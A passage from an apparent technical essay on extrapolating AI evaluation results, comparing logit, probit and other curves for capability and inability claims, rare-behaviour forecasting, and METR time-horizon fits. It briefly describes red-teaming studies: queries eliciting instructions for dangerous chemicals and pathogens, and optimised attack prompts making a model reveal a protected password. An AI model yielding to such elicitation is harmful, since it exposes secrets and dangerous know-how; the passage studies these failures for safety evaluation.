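| 99% | 83% | 14.2 points |

Most of the rise in the outcome rate happens over the last ten points of the proxy score. On a 200-question test, a measured score of 95% has an uncertainty range of about 91% to 97%, and under this model the ends of that range correspond to outcome rates of 34% and 64%. The predictions also depend on the assumption of equal slopes. With the outcome rate still 5% at a score of 50%, a score of 95% would correspond to an outcome rate of 18% if the real task had half the proxy's slope, and 95% if it had double.

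Faulty items make this worse. Suppose 5% of the test's items reject every correct answer. The table below compares the true outcome rate with the rate an analyst would calculate by treating the recorded score as accurate, even if the analyst knew exactly how the two tasks were related.

| Sound items solved | Recorded score | True outcome rate | Rate from the recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% | 23% |
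| 95% | 90.3% | 49% | 32% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% | 44% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 98% | 48% |

Once the proxy stops separating models at 95%, a score near that level gives only a lower bound on ability. A model that just reaches the ceiling and one far beyond it get similar scores. No link function can recover the difference, so the developer needs a harder proxy.

Benchmark saturation is common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. They distinguish this from stagnation, in which the leading models are also indistinguishable but could still improve. Using an index based on the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models, they rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. This count is fragile, because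 changing how strongly the index depends on test size left only about a fifth of the benchmarks in the same one of its five categories, although the ranking changed little. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot reliably distinguish saturation from stagnation.

A plateau can also come from the test itself. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rejects working solutions to many of the tasks that models often fail. An analyst who attributed that plateau to the models' limits would underestimate them.

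### Outcome rates too small to observe

Trials also have a resolution floor, since a study with n attempts can't record a success rate between zero and 1/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise call an operation safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Sample counts for AI models can be much larger. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) calculates that a model with no successes in 8,192 samples could still have a success rate of 0.037%.

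A success rate of zero has no finite log-odds, and an analyst who replaces it with a small number such as 0.1% is fitting the curve to a value that nobody measured. Fitting the success counts directly avoids this, because the calculation then treats zero successes as compatible with a range of rates.

Observing one success takes far fewer samples than measuring the success rate accurately. For a small rate p, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) puts the number of samples needed for a relative standard error of h at about 1 / (h²p). If p is 0.1%, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one success, but estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000.

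*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to a problem until r of them pass. If this takes K samples, the estimated success rate is r/K. Easy problems need few samples, which leaves more of the budget for hard ones. Hu and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 samples per problem and found success rates of around 0.001% in small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test. Sampling this many times is feasible for AI models working alone but impossible with human participants.

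These tiny rates rose steadily with model size. On several tasks, ln(−ln p) was close to linear in the logarithm of the number of parameters, which is the log-log link with log size as the predictor. Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems, and the measured rate was 5.990%. Their three other predictions with the same method were off by about 2%, 3% and 19%. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model in the fit, so the experiment is stronger evidence that tiny rates can be measured than that they can be used for long extrapolations.

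PassUntil works only on tasks that models cannot pass by guessing. Hu and colleagues usually stopped after one or two passes and estimated the pass rate as r/K, the number of passes divided by the number of samples. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, this estimate averages about 0.7%, because lucky early passes dominate the average. In a further set of eight tasks, five improved faster than the straight line as models grew. In the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues call the faster growth accelerated emergence and consider it hard to predict. It is also dangerous for a claim that a model lacks a capability, because a line fitted to small models would underestimate large ones.

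Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, also sampled heavily, but they estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. They considered k up to 10,000, and their method needs more than k samples per problem.

A developer may need more than a precise average success rate, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose a test makes one attempt on each of many targets and 0.1% succeed. This result could occur if every target has a 0.1% chance of being broken into at each attempt, or if one target in 1,000 can always be broken into and the rest never can. With 1,000 attempts per target, an attacker would break into 63% of targets in the first case but still only 0.1% in the second.

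Singh and Singh (2026) prove the general version in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. With n samples per task, the distribution of success counts determines the chance of at least one success in k attempts for k up to n, but generally not for larger k, no matter how many tasks the tester adds. Using existing data with 10,000 samples per mathematics or programming problem, they show that 16 samples per problem would have left the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in one case and more than 2,600 in another. With 64 samples, the uncertainty on one set of mathematics problems fell to about 3%. A developer worried about attackers who make 1,000 attempts should therefore spend more of the testing budget on repeated attempts at each task.

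### Estimating the limits or fixing them

Analysts who fit sigmoids to benchmark scores have treated the floor and ceiling in two ways. Both curves below predict a score from the model's loss L, which is lower for better models.

| Source | Curve | Floor | Ceiling | Parameters fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densing Law (2024) | c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d | d, estimated | c + d, estimated | 4 |
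| SuperValid (2026) | γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(α(L − β))) | γ, set to chance level | 1, fixed | 2 |

(The letters are those of the original works, so d is the floor in one curve here and the ceiling in the four-parameter sigmoid above.)

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimated all four parameters. The small models they trained for the purpose mostly scored at chance, which showed where the floor was but not how the curve rises. They therefore added well-trained models and intermediate training checkpoints, and the resulting curve predicted the scores of two much larger models well. This approach assumes that the data reach both ends of the curve and that every model has the same floor and ceiling. It is also sensitive near the ceiling. Xiao and colleagues run the curve backwards to find the loss that corresponds to a score, and a score above the estimated ceiling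 has no corresponding loss.

*SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fixed both limits and fitted only the steepness and midpoint. Its average squared error across six areas of ability corresponds to a typical error of about four percentage points. Fixing the limits makes the fit more stable, but it assumes that a model with no ability guesses at random and that a perfect model would get every item right. In practice, a perfect model would lose marks on faulty items, and a weak model can score below chance by failing to give its answer in the required format.

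Estimated ceilings can be very unreliable. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from one family, Pythia, on 128 school mathematics problems and fitted two curves to the same success rates. The curve based on training compute implied a ceiling of about 14% for a single attempt, while the curve based on model size and the amount of training data implied about 2%. Models from other families have since solved well over 90% of such problems. The estimates in the compute-based curve stabilized only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target model's training compute.

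Developers have far fewer data points on the outcome rate of a dangerous task than any of these studies had. They also have no equivalent of the chance level on a multiple-choice test, but they can measure the floor with a control group. They usually have to assume the ceiling. The evaluation group METR has fitted some, but not all, of its curves for AI agents with a reliability ceiling below 100%.

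## Why curves that fit the same anchors disagree at the threshold

The choice of curve matters most when reasonable curves lead to different verdicts on the same candidate model. The following example is invented, but it has more anchors than a developer is likely to have.

Five anchor studies each gave 40 participants access to a different model. The models scored 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on the proxy, and 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 participants succeeded, respectively. The threshold is an outcome rate of 50%, twice the highest rate in the studies. The developer has two candidate models, which score 75 and 90, and wants to claim that both are below the threshold.

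### Seven curves through five points

To fit the logit link by least squares, the analyst first converts each outcome rate to log-odds.

| Proxy score | Successes out of 40 | Outcome rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5.0% | 2 to 38 | −2.944 |
| 30 | 3 | 7.5% | 3 to 37 | −2.512 |
| 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 5 to 35 | −1.946 |
| 50 | 7 | 17.5% | 7 to 33 | −1.551 |
| 60 | 10 | 25.0% | 10 to 30 | −1.099 |

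The average score is 40 and the average log-odds are −2.010. For the slope, the analyst multiplies each score's distance from 40 by its log-odds, adds the five products (46.53), and divides by the sum of the squared distances (1,000):

b = 46.53 / 1,000 = 0.0465

a = −2.010 − 0.0465 × 40 = −3.872

A 50% outcome rate means log-odds of zero, so the threshold score is 3.872 / 0.0465, or about 83. The outcome rate is 41% at a score of 75 (log-odds −0.38) and 58% at a score of 90 (log-odds 0.32). If we instead fit the success counts by maximum likelihood, the threshold score moves by less than half a point.

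The same steps with other transformations give the other rows below.

| Curve | Threshold score | Rate at proxy 75 | Rate at proxy 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (straight line) | 113 (unreachable) | 31% | 39% |
| Logistic with a 40% ceiling | never | 32% | 36% |
| Probit | 88 | 38% | 52% |
| Logit | 83 | 41% | 58% |
| Logit, on the log-odds of the score | 81 | 40% | 68% |
| Complementary log-log | 80 | 43% | 67% |
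| Log | 76 | 48% | 88% |

All seven curves put the candidate with a score of 75 below the threshold. For the candidate with a score of 90, two curves support the inability claim and five contradict it, with predictions from 36% to 88%. (The table omits the Cauchy link because it fits these anchors worse: fitted the same way, it predicts 14 successes in the last study, which had 10.)

The seven curves nearly agree at the anchors, where each comes within 0.6 of a participant of every observed count. The logit and probit curves differ by half a percentage point at a score of 60 and by almost six points at 90. The gap between the logit curve and the straight line grows from about 2 points to 19 between the same two scores.

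Curves that fit the same anchors disagree at the threshold because the anchors mainly determine each curve's height and slope near the middle of the data. Curves that agree on both still bend differently, and the effect of the bend grows roughly with the square of the distance from the middle. The outer anchors are 20 points from the middle and the stronger candidate is 50 points from it, so a difference in bend has at least six times as much effect at the candidate's score as at the outer anchors.

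### How many trials would tell the links apart

Statisticians compare how well two curves fit by their *log-likelihoods*. A curve's log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the observed results. Here the logit curve's log-likelihood is about 0.2 higher than the straight line's, so the results are only 1.2 times as probable under the logit curve. A curve that passed exactly through all five points would have a log-likelihood 0.01 higher than the logit curve's. The choice between the logit curve and the straight line therefore has to be based on something other than the anchors.

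Larger studies would help distinguish the curves, but slowly. Suppose the fitted logit curve is the truth and the developer wants its expected lead in log-likelihood to reach 2, which would make the results about seven times as probable under the true curve as under its rival. Reaching that lead over the fitted line takes roughly 340 trials per anchor, or 1,700 in total. Reaching it over the fitted probit curve takes at least 12,000 per anchor, or 60,000 participants in total, nearly 400 times as many as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Both numbers are too low, because the analyst would refit the rival curve to the new data, bringing it closer to the truth. Refitting the line raises the first number to more than 400 trials per anchor.

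It takes many observations to tell a logit curve from a probit curve. Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination Between Alternative Binary Response Models*, calculated how often a significance test would detect a normal (probit) response curve when the null hypothesis was logistic, and the reverse. They considered experiments with three dose levels and worked out which spacing best separates the two curves. They found that experimenters need about 1,000 observations for "even modest sensitivity". Developers can rarely match that design, because they can't choose their models' proxy scores as freely as an experimenter chooses doses. In the invented example, all five anchors lie between outcome rates of 5% and 25%, where logit and probit are very close.

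Where the anchors lie matters more than how many participants they have. If the developer could add one anchor study of a model scoring 75, about 100 participants would give the logit curve the same expected lead over the line as the 1,700 above. The same lead over probit would take about 1,200 participants instead of 60,000. A developer who can afford one more study should therefore run it on the highest-scoring model available.

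Agreement between two popular links is also weak evidence that either is correct. In one simulation, Gündüz and Fokoué generated data from a Cauchy curve whose success rate ran only from 50% to about 65%, and fitted logit and probit models to the data. Both links were wrong, but the slopes of the two fits were almost perfectly correlated across repetitions, so checking one fit against the other would not have revealed the error.

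### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval for a predicted outcome rate usually assumes that the link is correct. It reflects how much a and b would vary if someone repeated the anchor studies with new participants. For the logit curve in the example, the 95% interval is about 20% to 65% at a score of 75 and 24% to 85% at 90. All seven point predictions support the claim about the weaker candidate, but the anchors therefore do not firmly establish even that claim.

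With 40 participants per anchor, sampling error and the choice of curve contribute about equally to the uncertainty in the prediction at 90. The logit prediction there has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the predictions of the seven curves have a standard deviation of 17 points. An analyst who reports only the logit interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of curve.

Adding participants reduces sampling error, but it does not reduce the disagreement between links until the studies are large enough to rule some links out. With 4,000 participants per anchor, the logit interval at a score of 90 would shrink to between 54% and 61%. The fitted probit, complementary log-log and log curves predict 52%, 67% and 88% at that score, all outside the interval. If the logit curve were true, its log-likelihood would still be expected to exceed each of theirs by less than 1, too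 little to rule any of them out. An analyst with 20,000 participants could therefore publish a narrow interval around 58% while the data remained compatible with 88%.

A method for including both kinds of uncertainty comes from Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*. The analyst lists several plausible models, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights by how well each model fits the data. If model i then has weight wᵢ and predicts a mean mᵢ with variance vᵢ, and m is the weighted average of the means, the total variance is

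Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²

The first sum is the uncertainty within the models and the second is the disagreement between them. Choosing a single best model sets the second sum to zero.

Draper applies this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and engineers had reason to think that cold made the rings more likely to fail. The forecast for the launch was 31 °F (about −1 °C), and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53 °F (about 12 °C). The data show whether the primary O-ring had eroded in each of the six joints on each earlier flight, which gives 138 yes-or-no observations.

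Draper fitted six models to these data, starting with equal weights.

| Model | Weight after fitting | Mean estimated chance of erosion at 31 °F |
|---|---|---|
| Probit in temperature | 30.0% | 85% |
| Logit in temperature | 28.6% | 90% |
| Complementary log-log in temperature | 28.2% | 97% |
| Logit in temperature and test pressure | 6.4% | 88% |
| Logit with a squared temperature term | 6.3% | 54% |
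| No effect of temperature | 0.5% | 5% |

The curves for the first five models nearly coincide over the temperatures of the earlier flights, so the models' weights give almost no information about which link is right at 31 °F. The three models that use only temperature, each with a different link, get almost equal weights. The combined estimate has a mean of 88%, about the same as in an earlier analysis by Dalal and colleagues that used the logit curve alone. Its variance is more than twice as large as under the logit alone, and disagreement between the models accounts for about 30% of that variance. The 90% interval widens from 50–100% to 33–100%. Draper calculates that the combined estimate contains about as much information as a single observation at 31 °F.

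The wider interval did not change the verdict on Challenger, since the risk was unacceptable either way. Draper's other example, a forecast of oil prices, shows that a wider interval can change a verdict. In 1980 a group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten economic models under twelve scenarios. In their main scenario, the ten forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, with implied 90% limits of $27 and $51. The actual price was about $13. When Draper added the other scenarios and the error of each individual forecast, the standard deviation rose to about $30, but $13 was still just below the first percentile of the distribution. Averaging over models widens the interval considerably, but only to the extent that the included models' predictions differ.

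The average also depends on which curves are included. In the invented example, an analyst who averaged only the line, the 40%-ceiling curve and the probit would predict 42% for the candidate with a score of 90, which supports the inability claim. Averaging the other four curves gives 70%. The analyst can't use the anchors to choose between these lists, because all seven curves fit them. Averaging is still better than reporting one curve, but a developer should also report each curve's prediction so that readers can see how much the average depends on the choice of curves.

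The wrong link can give poor probabilities even within the range of the data. Koenker and Yoon find serious bias in applications that need accurate probability estimates, such as inability claims. They also find that Bayesian intervals from their more flexible links sometimes contain the true value less often than they should.

### Which curve is cautious at a threshold of 1%

For a much graver harm, the developer in the example might set the threshold at 1%, which is below all five anchors.

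| Curve | Rate at proxy 0 | Score at which the curve reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (straight line) | −6.5% | 15 |
| Logit, on the log-odds of the score | 0% | 5 |
| Logistic with a 40% ceiling | 1.5% | none |
| Probit | 1.6% | none |
| Logit | 2.0% | none |
| Complementary log-log | 2.2% | none |
| Log | 2.3% | none |

An analyst who used the line would accept an inability claim for any model that scores below 15. With the logit curve, no model would qualify, not even one that failed every proxy item. The logit result could be realistic if the outcome rate has a floor, but the anchors don't show that it does.

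The line therefore predicts less harm than the logit curve at both low and high scores. At a threshold of 50% it clears every possible candidate, and at 1% it clears some that the logit curve does not. This happens because a logistic curve bends upward wherever the outcome rate is below 50%, which is where all five anchors lie. A straight line fitted to an upward-bending curve crosses it twice, here at scores of about 26 and 54. The line runs above the curve between the crossings and below it on both sides. If the logit curve is right, the line underestimates harm outside the anchors in both directions.

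The order reverses if the anchors are all above 50%, where a logistic curve bends downward. Suppose that models scoring 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 had outcome rates of 75%, 82.5%, 87.5%, 92.5% and 95%, the mirror image of the original data. The fitted line would give 56.5% even at a score of zero, so an analyst with a 50% threshold could not clear any model. With the logit curve, the analyst could clear models that score below 17. If the anchors lie on both sides of 50%, the line usually falls below the logit curve at low scores and above it at high scores, which makes the line less cautious for a low threshold and more cautious for a high one.

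Among the curved links, with anchors this low, the log curve bends upward most, followed by the complementary log-log, logit and probit curves, and their predictions have that order at both ends. If the predictor scale changes, the order can differ between the two ends. The logit on log-odds predicts a higher outcome rate than the logit on raw scores at a score of 90 but a lower one at zero, so it is more cautious for a threshold at 90 and less cautious for one at zero. A developer who calls a curve conservative therefore also needs to state the threshold and where the anchors lie.

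*Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks* (Fygenson, 2008) makes this choice explicit. It ranks links by how pessimistic they are about an adverse outcome, so that decision-makers can pick a set of models that matches their attitude to risk. Fygenson separates uncertainty about the model within the range of the data from uncertainty beyond it, and says the latter "cannot be data driven". This is a sound principle for inability claims, provided the developer picks the pessimistic curve before seeing the verdict under each curve. Toxicologists have faced the same disagreement between curves when estimating the risk from low chemical doses.

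### Forecasting rare behaviour from a straight tail

Developers also extrapolate when they estimate how badly a single model might behave in use. They test it on perhaps a thousand queries, while users will send it billions. This extrapolation is from common queries to rare ones rather than from weak models to strong ones, but the result still depends on the assumed shape of a tail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that a model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Like the tiny success rates that PassUntil measures, it can be above zero when an ordinary test finds nothing. They convert each probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, their method assumes that for high scores

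ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed, −(ln n + b) / a.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.06% and one in 1,000 has one above 1.1%. These probabilities correspond to scores of about −2.0 and −1.5. Under the assumption, each further tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5 to the score. One query in 10,000 should therefore score above −1.0, an elicitation probability of 6.6%, and one in 100,000 should score above −0.5, a probability of 19%.

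This is a log link with the share of queries in place of the outcome rate and ψ as the predictor. Jones and colleagues compared it with a baseline that assumes normally distributed scores, which amounts to a probit link. They tested both methods on the same queries, which asked for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

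| Measure | Straight tail | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest elicitation probability, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the share of high-risk queries, in powers of ten | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |

The last row concerns how many queries have an elicitation probability above a chosen level, such as 50%, when the test contained none or almost none. The straight tail was wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, and the normal distribution by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. The shape of the tail explains only part of this difference, because the normal distribution used every score in the test, most of them from harmless queries, while the straight tail used only the top ten. The comparison therefore also supports fitting a curve to the data nearest the region of interest.

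These results are good for a method this simple, but an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also point out that forecasts based on ten scores are noisy, and that the test may be too small to reach the part of the tail that matters. They checked forecasts over at most three powers of ten and drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt their queries to the model.

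*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when the forecast fails. The logarithm of S falls in a straight line for an exponential distribution, but not for a normal, lognormal, Pareto or bounded one. The table below gives simple examples of each. In these examples, the line passes through the exact scores that one input in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed, so there is no sampling error.

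| Distribution of scores | 1 in 100 exceeds | 1 in 1,000 exceeds | Line's forecast for 1 in a million | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Normal | 2.33 | 3.09 | 5.38 | 4.75 |
| Bounded (uniform from 0 to 1) | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1.026 | 1.000 |
| Lognormal | 10.2 | 22.0 | 57 | 116 |
| Pareto (S = 1 / score³) | 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 100 |

The forecast is too high when the score's tail is lighter than exponential, as with normal and bounded distributions, and too low when it is heavier. Taking logarithms of the score can reverse the error. The forecast is too low for a lognormal score but too high for its logarithm, which is normally distributed.

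Sampling error also biases the forecast. The method assigns the highest of M test scores a rarity of 1 in M + 1, but in a random sample the top score is often rarer than that. With ten points, the fitted forecast is somewhat too high on average, even if the tail is exactly exponential. This error is conservative for an inability claim, but its size varies from sample to sample, so the developer can't rely on it as a safety margin.

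A more dangerous error occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test happened to miss. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case with a model instructed never to reveal a password. Attack prompts optimised against the model made up 0.32% of the inputs. A test of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No curve fitted to the ordinary prompts could predict the attacks, however well it fitted those prompts.

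The same failure occurred with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one example with 250 test prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by a factor of about 60, though they chose that example to illustrate a large error. These results are compatible with the better forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who used queries generated from a common set of instructions. But they make good forecasts on generated queries weak evidence about what real users will provoke.

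Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that a straight line fits its tail better. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error when forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. This lowered the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A version that changes the model as little as possible lowered it by a factor of 3.2 on the WildChat prompts.

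A model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this and always used the same split, the squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. They therefore block training updates that would raise a prompt's risk score. The method has so far worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it needs many scored training prompts.

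## Rival curves tested on AI performance data

There are too few anchor studies to show which curve is right, but tests of AI agents produce thousands of results, enough to compare curves directly. The best-studied set comes from METR, which tests agents on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. Each agent typically attempts each task six to eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

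### A logistic curve in task length

METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the agent's success rate on a task, and t is the task's length, measured as the time a skilled person needs to do it. The curve uses a logit link with the logarithm of task length as the predictor. The fit estimates h, the task length at which p is 50%, and β, which sets the curve's steepness. The length h is called the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon, where p is 80%, is h · (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by March 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

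An inability claim concerns different models on the same task, whereas each of METR's curves follows one agent across many tasks. The formula depends on h and t only through the difference between ln h and ln t, so if all agents share the same β, halving a task's length has the same effect as doubling an agent's time horizon. The success rates of many agents on one task, plotted against the logarithm of their horizons, would then follow the same curve in mirror image. METR's data also run from near-certain success to near-certain failure, so they test parts of the curve that a few anchors at low outcome rates cannot. They do not show that a given proxy score is a good predictor, or that laboratory work follows the same curve as automatically scorable software tasks.

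### Eleven alternatives for one model

In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its results depend on the choice of curve. It had just corrected its fitting procedure, which had mistakenly penalised steep slopes. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The note compares the standard logistic curve with eleven alternatives. Some use a different link, such as the Cauchy curve. Others keep the logistic curve but give every agent the same slope, lower the ceiling, or minimise squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood. Four smooth the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varies by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable choices, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most other models' horizons vary less because they are further from the end of the task suite.

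METR also corrected several of these fits for errors in the task lengths. The table gives approximate horizons for Opus 4.6 before and after that correction.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50%, corrected | 80%, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 7.6 hours | 76 min |
| Logistic, ceiling of 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 77 min | 7.1 hours | 85 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 min | 6.8 hours | 74 min |
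| Logistic, same slope for all agents | 8.4 hours | 96 min | 7.9 hours | 90 min |

Even this modest spread can change whether a model is judged to be above the threshold. Suppose the harmful task takes a person 10 hours and the threshold is 50%. The uncorrected curve with its own slope puts Opus 4.6 above the threshold, while the curve with the shared slope puts it below. For an 80-minute task and an 80% threshold, the curve with its own slope puts the model below the threshold and the curve with the shared slope puts it above.

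Failures on easy tasks flatten the whole logistic curve, as lapses of attention did in Wichmann and Hill's example. If the curve gives a failure a probability of 0.1%, that failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. METR showed the effect by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this change only improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The predicted success rate on a 48-hour task, longer than any in the suite, would fall from about 30% to about 17%.

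METR tried a remedy like Wichmann and Hill's. It multiplied the predicted success rates by 0.995, so that an agent always has at least a 0.5% chance of failing. METR based this number, without careful consideration, on research on human reliability, which puts the failure rate on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. The ceiling lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon only to about 11 hours, while removing the failures on short tasks altogether lowers it to 9. Opus 4.6 therefore probably fails short tasks more often than the 0.5% allows for.

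### Held-out tasks and noisy lengths

To compare the curves, METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve to an agent's other results, and predicted the agent's results on the removed tasks. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures used. The Weibull curve, a local regression without a fixed formula, and most of the other logistic fits did similarly well. All the curves used the same data and the same predictor, so the comparison nearly isolates the choice of curve. But the removed tasks were mostly no longer than the remaining ones, so the experiment tests interpolation. A test of extrapolation would remove the longest tasks and predict the results on those.

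The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Dropping the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few machine-learning research tasks on which the model does unusually well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon, which contains all the 50% horizons in the table above.

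Errors in the predictor also distort the curve. METR measures most task lengths by timing people, and uses estimates where it has no successful human attempt. It calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks listed at eight hours really take three, so agents pass more "long" tasks than they should and the fitted curve is too flat. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This is also an extrapolation, and METR can't rule out a reduction of 0 to 60% in the 50% horizons of leading models. After the correction, the four curves in the table give horizons of 6.8 to 7.9 hours instead of 8.4 to 12.0. Much of their disagreement evidently came from noise in the predictor, which is a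 reason to measure proxy scores precisely before debating which link to use.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, studied the same errors across METR's models. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts all the horizons together, so it affects the trend much less than the level, on which an inability claim depends.

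### Is log task length the right scale?

The comparisons above use the logarithm of task length, ln t, as the predictor. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) test that choice in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They keep the logit link but replace ln t with a flexible increasing function of task length, which they estimate from the data and share across all 26 AI models.

The function is nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Tasks in this range take people very different amounts of time but are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and would be equal improvements if the function were a straight line in log length.

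Nguyen and Fithian used twelve measures of predictive accuracy to compare the fits on held-out data. The logistic curve with a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on eleven of them, and the flexible versions did better still. METR had tried flexible curves before without success, probably because it fitted one to each model separately. Pooling the models provides enough data to estimate the curve's shape. A developer with five anchor studies doesn't have such pooled data, so it could miss a flat stretch between the anchors and the threshold, which would shift the threshold score.

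In August 2026, METR's methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still described fitting a separate logistic curve for each agent. Since May 2026 the page has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds a floor for guessing to the logistic curve for benchmarks with multiple-choice questions. It also cautions that many of its horizons lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks.

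In November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update's appendices cover diagnostics for time horizons and a modelling method called MCI, so METR no longer seems to rely on the original curve alone. Longer tasks should help more than a better formula, because they let METR measure some of what it previously had to extrapolate.

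### A dispute about tails

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one time horizon:

p = 2^(−t/h)

This curve comes from applying the earlier calculation for a task of several steps to task length. It has one parameter, while METR's has two, and it predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord drew the new curves over METR's plots, judged that they fitted about as well overall, and called for a formal test.

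The human results already looked different. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate, the 12-hour figure should be about 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetical slip that understates the discrepancy.)

Hamilton (2026) ran a formal comparison in January 2026, using the Weibull curve from the statistics of survival times:

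p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

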